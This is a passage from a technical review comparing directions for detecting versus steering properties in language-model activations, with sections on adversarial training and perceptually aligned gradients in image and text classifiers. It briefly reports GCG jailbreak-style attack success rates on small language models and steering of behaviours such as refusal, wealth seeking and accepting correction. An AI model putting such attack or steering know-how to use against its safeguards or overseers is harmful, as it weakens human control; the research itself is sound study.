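Ilyas and colleagues found a similar blend in a slightly different problem. They fit the means and covariance of two Gaussian classes by maximum likelihood while an attacker shifted each example to make it as unlikely as possible. They traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier measures a change relative to the spread of the data, but the attacker's limit applies to the change's Euclidean length. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures then agree.

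Their second theorem gives the result of robust training. The model still learns the true means, but it replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + kI + \sqrt{k\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where k is zero without an attacker and, for small budgets, grows roughly with the square root of ε. With k = 0.1, the variance of 4 in the example rises to 4.20, a change of 5%, while the variance of 0.01 rises to 0.137, almost fourteen times as large. The gradient Σᵣ⁻¹Δμ then makes an angle of 69 degrees with Δμ instead of 78. These figures only illustrate the formula, which Ilyas and colleagues prove for budgets up to some limit and for a relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

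According to the third theorem, robust training can reduce the largest angle between the gradient and the mean difference, taken over all possible mean differences. The theorem covers only this worst case. If the mean difference lies along one of the axes of Σ, the angle is zero with or without an attacker. Ilyas and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

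These results show that robustness turns a linear classifier's gradient toward Δμ, which helps with steering only if Δμ is the better steering direction. None of them involves a model that produces an output.

### Comparing detection and steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested this by using the same directions for both tasks. They took three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and worked at a layer about 44% of the way through each. The two main properties they studied were truthfulness, using 5,882 true and false answers from the TruthfulQA question set, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They calculated Δμ and the within-class covariance from half of the data. They built w_λ for 13 values of λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ and added Δμ as the end point. Here τ is the average variance per coordinate, so λ = τ corresponds to λ = 2.005 in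 the two-dimensional example.

To test detection, they scored held-out texts with each direction and computed the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance). To test steering, they added the direction to the activation and measured the change in the model's preferences. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

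A longer push changes everything more, so a direction could appear to steer well simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at the same side effect, measured as before by the average divergence on neutral text:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where N is a set of 200 Wikipedia sentences, and p₀ and p_T are the predictions without and with the push. They set the budget at the K that Δμ produces when the push is a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth in Gemma, whose activations are far longer. The resulting budgets are small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. They tried six strengths of each direction and interpolated to find its effect at the budget.

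Detection and steering worked best at different values of λ in all six combinations of model and property. Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, which fell to 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference, Δμ. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to Δμ.

How much this weakens steering depends on the property. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the answer margin only 21% to 64% as far as Δμ did. No direction beat Δμ by the 10% that the researchers had required in advance, although one in Qwen beat it by 9.6%. For sentiment, the best detector had 0.99 to 1.11 times the effect of Δμ, and directions between the two did better. When the researchers chose λ on one half of the held-out reviews, the resulting direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ on the other half.

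Gemma is the clearest example of a model where a direction can steer a property without detecting it well. Its mean-difference direction steers both truthfulness and sentiment but barely detects them, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63 respectively, so an engineer who judged directions by detection alone would have discarded it.

Detection is best at λ = 0 when the covariance is known, as in the two-dimensional example. For the real models, however, Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate thousands of variances and covariances from fewer examples than the activation has dimensions. The estimated covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and some regularisation improves detection.

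### How far the result holds

In the main runs, the probe and the steering step worked on different texts. The sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, whereas the steered prompt contained 24 of them and an added phrase. For truthfulness, the steered prompt began with an instruction that the probe never saw. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matched texts, and the separation held in all six combinations. The effect of the direction at λ = τ, as a multiple of the effect of Δμ, changed as follows:

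| Property | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Most of the sentiment probe's apparent success therefore came from the mismatch between the texts. The advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment also disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the detection direction steered better than the mean difference (Δμ). This was mostly because Δμ became weaker, with its effect falling from 0.56 to 0.19 nats without the instruction. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the claim that the mean difference always steers better.

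The separation also appeared at other depths. In a sweep of ten layers per model with a coarser set of directions, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best detection direction in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where Δμ did not steer truthfulness at all. The separation did not depend on the exact budget. When the researchers reread their results at a quarter to four times the original side effect, the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond. They also tried rotating the activation toward a direction instead of adding to it, and the separation remained in the four combinations where rotation reached the budget.

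A simple geometric model explains much of the pattern. It assumes that the output responds only to the part of the push along Δμ. The effect of w_λ, relative to a push along Δμ itself, is then the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by how much stronger a push the budget allows along w_λ. Near the detection end, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The model predicted where steering would peak in all six combinations. It underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the push at right angles to Δμ must also have changed the output there.

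The difference between the two directions was less clear for a third property. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward "I don't know" on trivia questions and counted new abstentions on questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently across repeated samples. In Llama, Δμ raised abstentions by 44 percentage points and the detection direction by 32. In Qwen the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both directions added 18 points.

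They also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Detection and steering need different maps, because a steering direction is a displacement, which is transferred with the map from the first model to the second, while a probe is a rule for scoring activations, which is transferred with the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. For truthfulness and sentiment, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while a transferred mean difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. The two percentages measure different things, and the maps fitted the test texts poorly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

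The steering measurements are also limited because they track shifts in the model's preferences, which do not necessarily change its answer. The truthfulness measurements use only one dataset, the same one used to find the directions.

### Probes trained by gradient descent

Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, and they caution that the results may not apply to trained probes. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate its training examples perfectly. In that case, as the penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression tends toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. That direction is not necessarily in the family w_λ.

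*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes inference-time intervention, a 2023 steering method that trains a linear classifier, or probe, on activations and adds its weight vector to them while the model runs. The vector is scaled to one standard deviation of the activations in that direction. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the paper that introduced the method was among the first to find that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe.

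Im and Li explain how the two directions are related during training. A logistic classifier that starts with all its weights at zero gives every example a probability of one half, so every example has equal influence on the first update. For N pairs of activations h₊ and h₋ with and without the property, and a learning rate η, the weights after that update are

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4N}\Big(\sum_i h_{+,i} - \sum_i h_{-,i}\Big),$$

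which is exactly parallel to the mean difference. Later updates give more influence to the examples that the classifier still gets wrong, and the direction can drift. It follows that stopping early should keep a probe closer to Δμ, much as a larger λ does.

They also prove that the mean difference is the best fixed vector for steering, in the sense that it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

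over all vectors v. The proof takes one line, because an average always minimises the expected squared distance. It defines success as landing close to the matching activation, so it doesn't establish that the mean difference has the largest effect on the text.

Their experiments do test the output, by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and willingness to accept correction. In multiple-choice questions, the mean difference did better on all seven, giving the desired answer an average probability 6 to 27 percentage points higher than the trained classifier's vector did. In open-ended answers, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10, the mean difference did better on four behaviours and the classifier's vector on three. The classifier's vector had a large lead on willingness to accept correction, where it shifted the score by 7.58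 points, compared with 2.28 for the mean difference.

These comparisons are complicated by differences in how hard each method pushes. In the activations that Im and Li plotted, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. For multiple-choice questions, they chose the best multiplier for each method, up to 3, which may not have made up for the difference in length. For open-ended answers, they used a multiplier of 1 in each direction. They did not compare the methods at equal levels of side effects, so part of the mean difference's advantage on multiple-choice questions may come from pushing harder.

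Im and Li also found that, on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the desired answer, the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. They attribute the harm to applying a vector meant for activations without the behaviour to activations that already have it. This result fits the explanation above, because a method that pushed harder would do more of this damage and also gain more on the questions that the model got wrong.

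### A step that can reach any classifier score

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) improves the probe instead of replacing it. It trains a logistic classifier with a penalty on the size of its weights and picks the penalty that gives the highest validation accuracy. Across six models and six datasets, these probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference at the best layer, and 7 points more accurate averaged over all layers.

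Gao and colleagues also wanted directions that stay the same when the training data change slightly. They retrained each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, and measured the cosine between the resulting directions. The median cosine across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. The mean-difference direction was more stable than either. Like agreement between several probes, this stability makes it less likely that a direction is a quirk, but doesn't show that it controls the output.

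To steer, they calculate the exact length of the step that produces a chosen score. For a probe with weights ω and log-odds g(h) at the activation h, a step of length α along ω changes the log-odds to g(h) + α‖ω‖. The step that reaches a target g₀ is therefore

$$\alpha = \frac{g_0 - g(h)}{\|\omega\|}.$$

Gao and colleagues took this rule from earlier work and set the target probability to 0.9999 to add a property or 0.0001 to remove it. The steered activations reached the target in every case, on four datasets and in both directions. The formula guarantees this even for a probe trained on random labels, so reaching the target provides no evidence about the output.

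Moving an activation along any direction that is not exactly perpendicular to ω can produce any score. In the two-dimensional example, reaching a probability of 0.9999 from the negative mean takes a step of 0.44 along w. Along the first coordinate alone, it takes a step of 35, almost 18 standard deviations. The classifier gives both resulting activations the same score, although the first step barely changes the first coordinate and the second moves it far outside the range of the data.

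The length of the step does carry some information, because a very long step is more likely to take the activation off the data manifold. The median length in the experiments was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the dataset and direction, but the longest was 249.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target doesn't guarantee good text, so they tested the text separately. They steered the sentiment of 300 replies to neutral prompts about films, then had a language model rate the replies without telling it which method produced each one. Among the valid replies, their probe produced stronger sentiment than GCS, another method that estimates a direction from probes, at similar quality. This is evidence that a trained probe's direction can change what a model writes. The comparison did not include the mean difference, so it doesn't show whether the probe steers better than that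 method.

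## Robust training and gradients that people can recognise

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so robust training can only rotate one vector. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, and robust training changes it everywhere. An ordinary image classifier's gradient looks like noise, but a robust classifier's gradient traces the objects in the image, and following it far enough produces an image of the target class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Explanations for this alignment suggest when similar training might help a probe, although most of the evidence comes from images.

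### Adversarial training of a deep network

The method of Mądry and colleagues looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where f is the classifier, L its loss and ε the radius, the largest change that the attacker may make. No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so the method approximates it with a short attack on each batch of training images:

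1. Start from the training image, or from a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and take a small step that raises the loss.
3. If the total change now exceeds ε, move it back to the nearest allowed change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

The first four steps are called projected gradient descent. The norm measures the size of the change, usually as its overall length or as the largest change to any single number. For ImageNet, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) limited the length to 3 and used seven inner steps. Each image has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of length 3, spread evenly, moves each number by about 0.008, or 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

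The protection is mostly specific to the norm and radius used in training, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023), a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of length 0.5 had 60.8% accuracy under attacks of that length, but only 18.8% under attacks twice as long.

Robust training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove that this loss is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and thousands of others correlate with it very weakly. Combining the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse their correlations with the label by shifting each feature slightly. Any classifier that is 99% accurate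 on such data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

### Following the gradient of a robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. It looked like noise for ordinary networks but lined up with edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones. When they changed images along these gradients, well beyond the training radius, the images came to resemble another class if the network was adversarially trained, and became noisy versions of the originals if it was not.

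Santurkar and colleagues used this to generate pictures using only a classifier. They started from a blurry random image, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, and took 60 steps to increase the class score while staying within a distance of 40 of that image. That limit is 13 times the radius used in training and allows an average change of about 26 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. The results were recognisable members of the class, although the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

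These pictures scored well on one common measure of image quality and badly on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and should be low, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception Score by saying that the pictures are adversarial examples, which transfer between classifiers.

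The gradient of a robust classifier can also follow features that merely correlate with the class. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, it appeared to associate horses with blue sky. Following its gradient did not turn zebras into plausible horses. A network trained with a limit on the overall length of the change did much better on the same task. Robust training removes cues that small changes can reverse, but small changes cannot reverse a cue like blue sky. For the same reason, robust training would not stop a probe from associating friendliness with customer service.

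### Why accurate probabilities can have wrong gradients

Bayes' rule gives the gradient that a perfect classifier would have. It states that log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x). The class frequency p(y) does not depend on the input, so its gradient is zero, leaving

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The first term points toward more typical members of the class. The second subtracts the direction toward inputs that are more typical in general, leaving the change that makes the input more typical of the class in particular.

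Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a classifier learns this gradient. Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and has learned the correct log-probability plus a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x). The ripple changes the log-probability by at most 0.01, so it barely affects accuracy or loss. But its slope is 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −10 to 10. If the correct slope is 1, the classifier's slope varies between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign for 47% of inputs. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) with showing that the gradients of standard classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting their loss or accuracy.

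Adversarial training would barely penalise this ripple, because an attacker can gain at most 0.02 from it. If a score instead has a ripple of 0.001·sin(1000xᵢ) in each of 4,096 coordinates, the ripples mostly cancel on real data, and their sum is typically around 0.045. An attacker can align them all by moving each coordinate by little more than 0.003, which raises the sum to 4.1. Such an error adds very little to the ordinary training loss but a lot to the adversarial one.

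Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make part of this argument general. They define an error that compares the classifier's probabilities with the true ones at the worst point near each input. For small ε, and under an assumption about the classifier's confidence, it equals the ordinary error plus

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) - \nabla_x p_\theta(y \mid x)\big\|,$$

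where y is the most likely label at x. Lowering this error therefore pulls the classifier's gradient toward the true one. The loss of standard adversarial training gives an upper bound on the error, up to a constant, so reducing that loss helps at first.

Robust training, taken too far, makes the classifier too smooth. Standard adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an input, even where the true probabilities change. Pang and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 examples, where the trained network doesn't converge to the true probabilities. They offer their account of gradients as insight and don't claim it is conclusive.

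Even the exact gradient may be a poor choice for steering. For the two Gaussian classes of the linear case, the gradient is a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δμ, which can point in a very different direction from the mean difference, Δμ.

### Smoothing with noise

Robust classifiers do not have to come from adversarial training. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and averages the classifier's outputs:

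$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big].$$

When one class is far enough ahead in the average, a theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same within a certain distance of x. Averaging also removes fine ripples. For example, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 multiplies the ripple sin(1000x), and its slope, by e⁻⁵⁰.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether smoothing makes gradients recognisable. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and smoothed it with σ = 0.5, on pixel values between 0 and 1. As Santurkar and colleagues had done, they then changed each image by a distance of at most 40 to raise its score for a target class. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies. The images took on visible features of the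 target, though some lacked overall coherence. One solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. Images made with σ = 1 tended to show a single object, while those made with σ = 0.25 had parts of the object scattered across the picture.

These results support the idea that recognisable gradients come from robustness in general. However, Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye, as did most early researchers. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that claims about the human alignment of robust models are based mostly on visualisations.

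Training a linear probe on noisy activations changes its gradient, although averaging the gradient over noise does not. Adding noise of variance σ² to two Gaussian classes turns their covariance into Σ + σ²I, so the best classifier has weights proportional to (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹Δμ. These are the weights w_λ from the linear case with λ = σ². An engineer could therefore move a linear probe toward the mean difference by adding noise to its training data, without running any attack.

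### How much robustness recognisable gradients need

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different limits on the change to each pixel value. The gradients looked recognisable at every radius they tried, including one too small to provide much protection:

| Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attacks of 4/255 | Under attacks of 8/255 |
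|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

At a radius of 1/255 the network lost no accuracy. This is encouraging for steering, which needs the probe's gradient to point in a useful direction but doesn't need the probe to withstand a determined attacker. *MAGIC* (2022) builds on this idea with a "quasi-robust" network, trained at a small radius, that is used both to classify images and to create them.

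In two further tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, which don't depend on anyone's impression of a picture, networks trained at a moderate radius did better than those trained ordinarily or at the largest radius. In the first, networks trained on photographs of house numbers were tested on handwritten digits. Accuracy was 54.0% after ordinary training, 76.0% at a radius of 1/255, 77.3% at 4/255 and 69.3% at 8/255. The second used heatmaps from bird classifiers to draw a box around each bird. When the classifiers were given the correct species, the boxes matched human annotations for 60.4% of images after ordinary training, 77.9% at the smallest radius and 69.9% at the largest. Both tests measure what the networks have learned, and only indirectly the quality of their gradients.

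### Training the gradient directly

If robustness produces recognisable gradients, the reverse might also hold. To find out, Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers to have such gradients without showing them any attacked images. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_c,\ g(x,c)\big)\Big),$$

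where L_CE is the usual classification loss, f_θ(x)_c is the score of class c, and g(x, c) is a target direction for the gradient. The weight λ here sets the importance of the new term and has nothing to do with the λ of the linear case. The term depends only on the gradient's direction, so the classifier can't satisfy it by making the gradient small.

The simplest targets point from the image toward something in class c, such as one fixed example or the average of all examples. A more principled target uses the formula from Bayes' rule. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, estimates both ∇log p(x|y) and ∇log p(x) for noisy images, and the difference between them estimates the gradient of a perfect classifier. Ganz and colleagues chose a medium noise level. With too little noise, the two estimates were nearly identical and their difference was meaningless.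 With too much, the difference had little to do with the image.

They first checked by eye that the gradients had become recognisable, then measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A ResNet-18 gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks of length 0.5 | Attacks of 8/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
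| Gradients aimed at the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients aimed at the diffusion estimate | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

The new term made the networks far more robust but considerably less accurate. It did better than adversarial training in some other settings. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 74.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.0% under attacks of length 0.5, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for adversarial training. Increasing λ made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust.

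The result for the class average is the most relevant to steering. Its target is g(x, c) = μ_c − x, where μ_c is the average of class c. Averaging this target over the examples of another class gives exactly the mean difference between the two classes. If a nonlinear probe were trained in the same way, its gradients would point roughly along the mean difference but adapt to each activation.

### Robustness off the data manifold

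Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that a classifier's gradients become recognisable when it responds less to changes that take an image off the data manifold than to changes that keep it there. The data manifold is the small region that real images occupy in the space of all possible pixel values. At each image, a few directions lead to other plausible images, and the rest lead off the manifold.

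They prove that these are two descriptions of one property when the changes are small. For small random noise u, the output changes by about ∇f · u. The part of u that leaves the manifold therefore causes a share of the expected squared change equal to

$$\frac{\|\nabla f - P\,\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

where P projects a vector onto the directions that stay on the manifold. The same ratio is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A classifier that ignores noise off the manifold thus has a gradient that stays on it.

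Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should leave a classifier more sensitive along the data manifold than off it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity on the manifold to tell the classes apart but gains nothing from sensitivity elsewhere, so training can remove the off-manifold sensitivity without raising the ordinary loss. They support this argument with experiments but don't have a general proof.

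The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, estimated which directions stay on the manifold. In place of human judgement, the experiment used the perceptual similarity between each classifier's gradient and a diffusion model's estimate of ∇log p(x|y).

Gradients aligned best with the diffusion estimate at intermediate strengths of robust training. Weakly robust networks were accurate but sensitive to changes off the manifold, and their gradients looked noisy. Stronger training reduced this sensitivity while sensitivity on the manifold stayed roughly constant, and the gradients became recognisable. Excessively strong training also suppressed sensitivity on the manifold. At that point accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients no longer resembled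 the diffusion estimate. Adversarially trained networks showed the same decline on small ImageNet pictures.

This decline does not occur in the linear case, where more robustness only brings the gradient closer to the mean difference. Engineers can treat a sharp fall in a probe's accuracy on held-out activations as a warning that its gradients may already have started to get worse. The evidence for this is indirect, because the diffusion estimate lacks the −∇log p(x) term of the ideal gradient, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is only an approximation.

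A gradient can stay on the manifold without being meaningful, since a change of background can also produce a plausible image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the parts of an image that carry information about the label from distractors, which carry none. They added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distractor. Even an ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robust network showed a much larger difference. A background that is correlated with a class, as blue sky may have been with horses, counts as part of the signal rather than as a distractor.

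### A robust model of images and captions

CLIP, an OpenAI model, places images and captions in a shared space, so the similarity between an image and any sentence can serve as a score. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, found that CLIP's gradients with respect to the image were meaningless to a person, and that smoothing the model with noise helped only somewhat. They then briefly trained its image encoder on adversarial perturbations with a maximum length of 1.5, an average of about 1/255 per pixel value. They cite Aggarwal and colleagues as the reason for such a small limit.

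They tested the result with CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves until CLIP rates the drawing as a good match for a sentence. For each of 100 sentences, they made one drawing with the original CLIP and one with the robust version. Two other CLIP models then had to pick the right sentence for each drawing out of all 100. The table gives the share of drawings for which they succeeded:

| Model that guided the drawing | Random changes to the image at each step | First judge | Second judge |
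|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| Robust CLIP | No | 19% | 32% |
| Original CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Robust CLIP | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without random changes, the original CLIP's drawings did little better than chance (1%). CLIPDraw normally avoids this by computing the gradient from several randomly altered copies of the drawing, so that a pattern must raise the score in all of them. Using altered copies alone helped more than robust training alone, and it needs no retraining. A steering method could similarly average a probe's gradient over slightly altered activations or over paraphrases of the prompt. This would help only with a nonlinear probe, and the drawing experiment doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

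The judges had not supplied the gradient, so their success is better evidence than a rise in the guiding model's own score. However, the evidence still comes from similar models trained on similar data.

### Aligned gradients for text representations

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, applied the method of Ganz and colleagues to a text classifier. They used DistilBERT, a small model that turns text into vectors, and kept its weights fixed. They trained a classifier on DistilBERT's final vector for a special token placed at the start of each text. The classifier sorted Amazon reviews into 12 classes, one for each combination of four languages and three star ratings.

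For a review with hidden state h and a class y, they picked a random review from that class, with hidden state u_y, and trained the gradient toward

$$g = u_y - h.$$

On average this points from the current state to the mean of class y, much like the class-average target for images. For comparison, they trained one classifier without the extra term and another, called Identity, whose gradient had to reproduce the input. They then attacked all three with APGD, which takes many gradient steps, with Square, which searches at random and uses no gradients, and with FGSM, which takes one gradient step:

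| Classifier | APGD and Square, three settings | FGSM, step of 0.005 | FGSM, step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 31.2–36.5% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Identity | 25.0–28.3% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Gradient aimed at the class | 45.0–49.3% | 43.5% | 25.7% |

Aiming the gradient at other members of the class raised accuracy under every attack, by 12 to 17 percentage points. Identity lowered accuracy, so the benefit depends on the choice of target and not just on constraining the gradient. Square does not use gradients, so the improvement under it is evidence that the classifier is not resisting attacks merely by having uninformative gradients. Part of the gap could still come from a difference in accuracy on unaltered reviews, because these figures only measure accuracy under attack.

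The experiment shows that the link between aligned gradients and robustness extends to hidden states in at least one small model. It doesn't test steering, since DistilBERT doesn't generate text. For hidden states, "perceptually aligned" means only that the gradient points toward other examples of the class.

Gabrielli and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, requiring the gradient at each input token to help reconstruct the input. They attacked these variants and an ordinary model with GCG, an algorithm that uses gradients to find nonsensical prompts that lead to a chosen continuation. GCG succeeded 95.9% of the time against the ordinary model, 82.8% against the variant that was best at reconstructing text, and 0.8% against another variant. The 0.8% result persisted after retraining, and the researchers say it needs further investigation. The last variant's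 gradients recovered only 2.9% of the original words, compared with 20.9% for the ordinary model, so GCG may have failed because it lacked a useful gradient to follow.

### Choosing a radius for activations

Adversarially training a probe doesn't require retraining the language model, because the steering gradient passes only through the probe. In image networks, the gradient passes through every layer, and *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports that making only part of a network robust helps less than training all of it.

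It is hard to choose which changes to allow. Tsipras and colleagues write that the right set depends on the domain. Santurkar and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and for larger images they scaled it roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. That rule works because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. By the same rule, an activation of 4,096 numbers would get a radius of about 0.58, or 0.009 per coordinate. In Llama 3.1 8B, at the layer that Sadeghi and Becker studied, that radius is about 9% of the typical spread among texts with the same label. The same radius could be negligible in Gemma 3 12B, whose activations have much larger norms.

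One remedy is to set the radius as a fraction of the activation's length, as Sadeghi and Becker did for their steering budgets. Another is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training the probe, but this can cancel the benefit of robust training. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, both coordinates then have the same spread within each class, and the best robust classifier points in the same direction as the best ordinary one. In the original coordinates, that direction is still 78 degrees from the mean difference, whatever the radius. Robust training rotates the gradient toward the mean difference only if the attacker's budget is measured in the original units.

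A third option defines the allowed changes by their effect on the language model. In place of the perceptual limit used for images, it would admit any change that leaves the model's predictions nearly the same. For small changes δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after is about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. If the attacker may use any δ with δᵀFδ ≤ ε², the worst loss of margin for a linear probe with weights w is

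$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{w^\top F^{-1} w}.$$

This penalty is largest for weights in directions that barely affect the predictions. Adversarial training would therefore make the probe rely less on information that the later layers don't use, such as the grammatical information in the question-answering version of BERT. The idea follows from the algebra, but estimating F requires running the rest of the language model, and a property such as tone may show up many words later, beyond the predictions used to set the limit.

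Only steering experiments can decide between these options. Gabrielli and colleagues trained a robust probe but didn't steer a model with it, and Sadeghi and Becker steered models but didn't adversarially train a probe. A direct test would adversarially train nonlinear probes at several perturbation radii, steer with each probe's gradient at a strength that produces the same side effect, and measure the change in the text. It should also steer with the plain mean difference, because if robust training helps only by moving the gradient toward that vector, the vector itself would work as well and take far less compute.

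## Classifier guidance in image generators

Image generators provide the most direct test so far of whether a classifier's gradient produces the change described by its label. The gradient can guide a generator as it makes a picture, and anyone can then see whether the picture shows the intended class. Researchers have guided the same generator with an ordinary classifier and with a robust one. They have also tried classifiers trained only on clean images, and models that predict which pictures people will like.

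### The guided step

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each of several hundred steps. The predictions come from a neural network trained on photographs mixed with Gaussian noise at many levels. After a change of sign and scale, the predicted noise also gives ∇log p(xₜ), the direction in which a noisy image xₜ becomes more likely. The distribution p is the generator's prior, its estimate of which images are likely before a class is specified.

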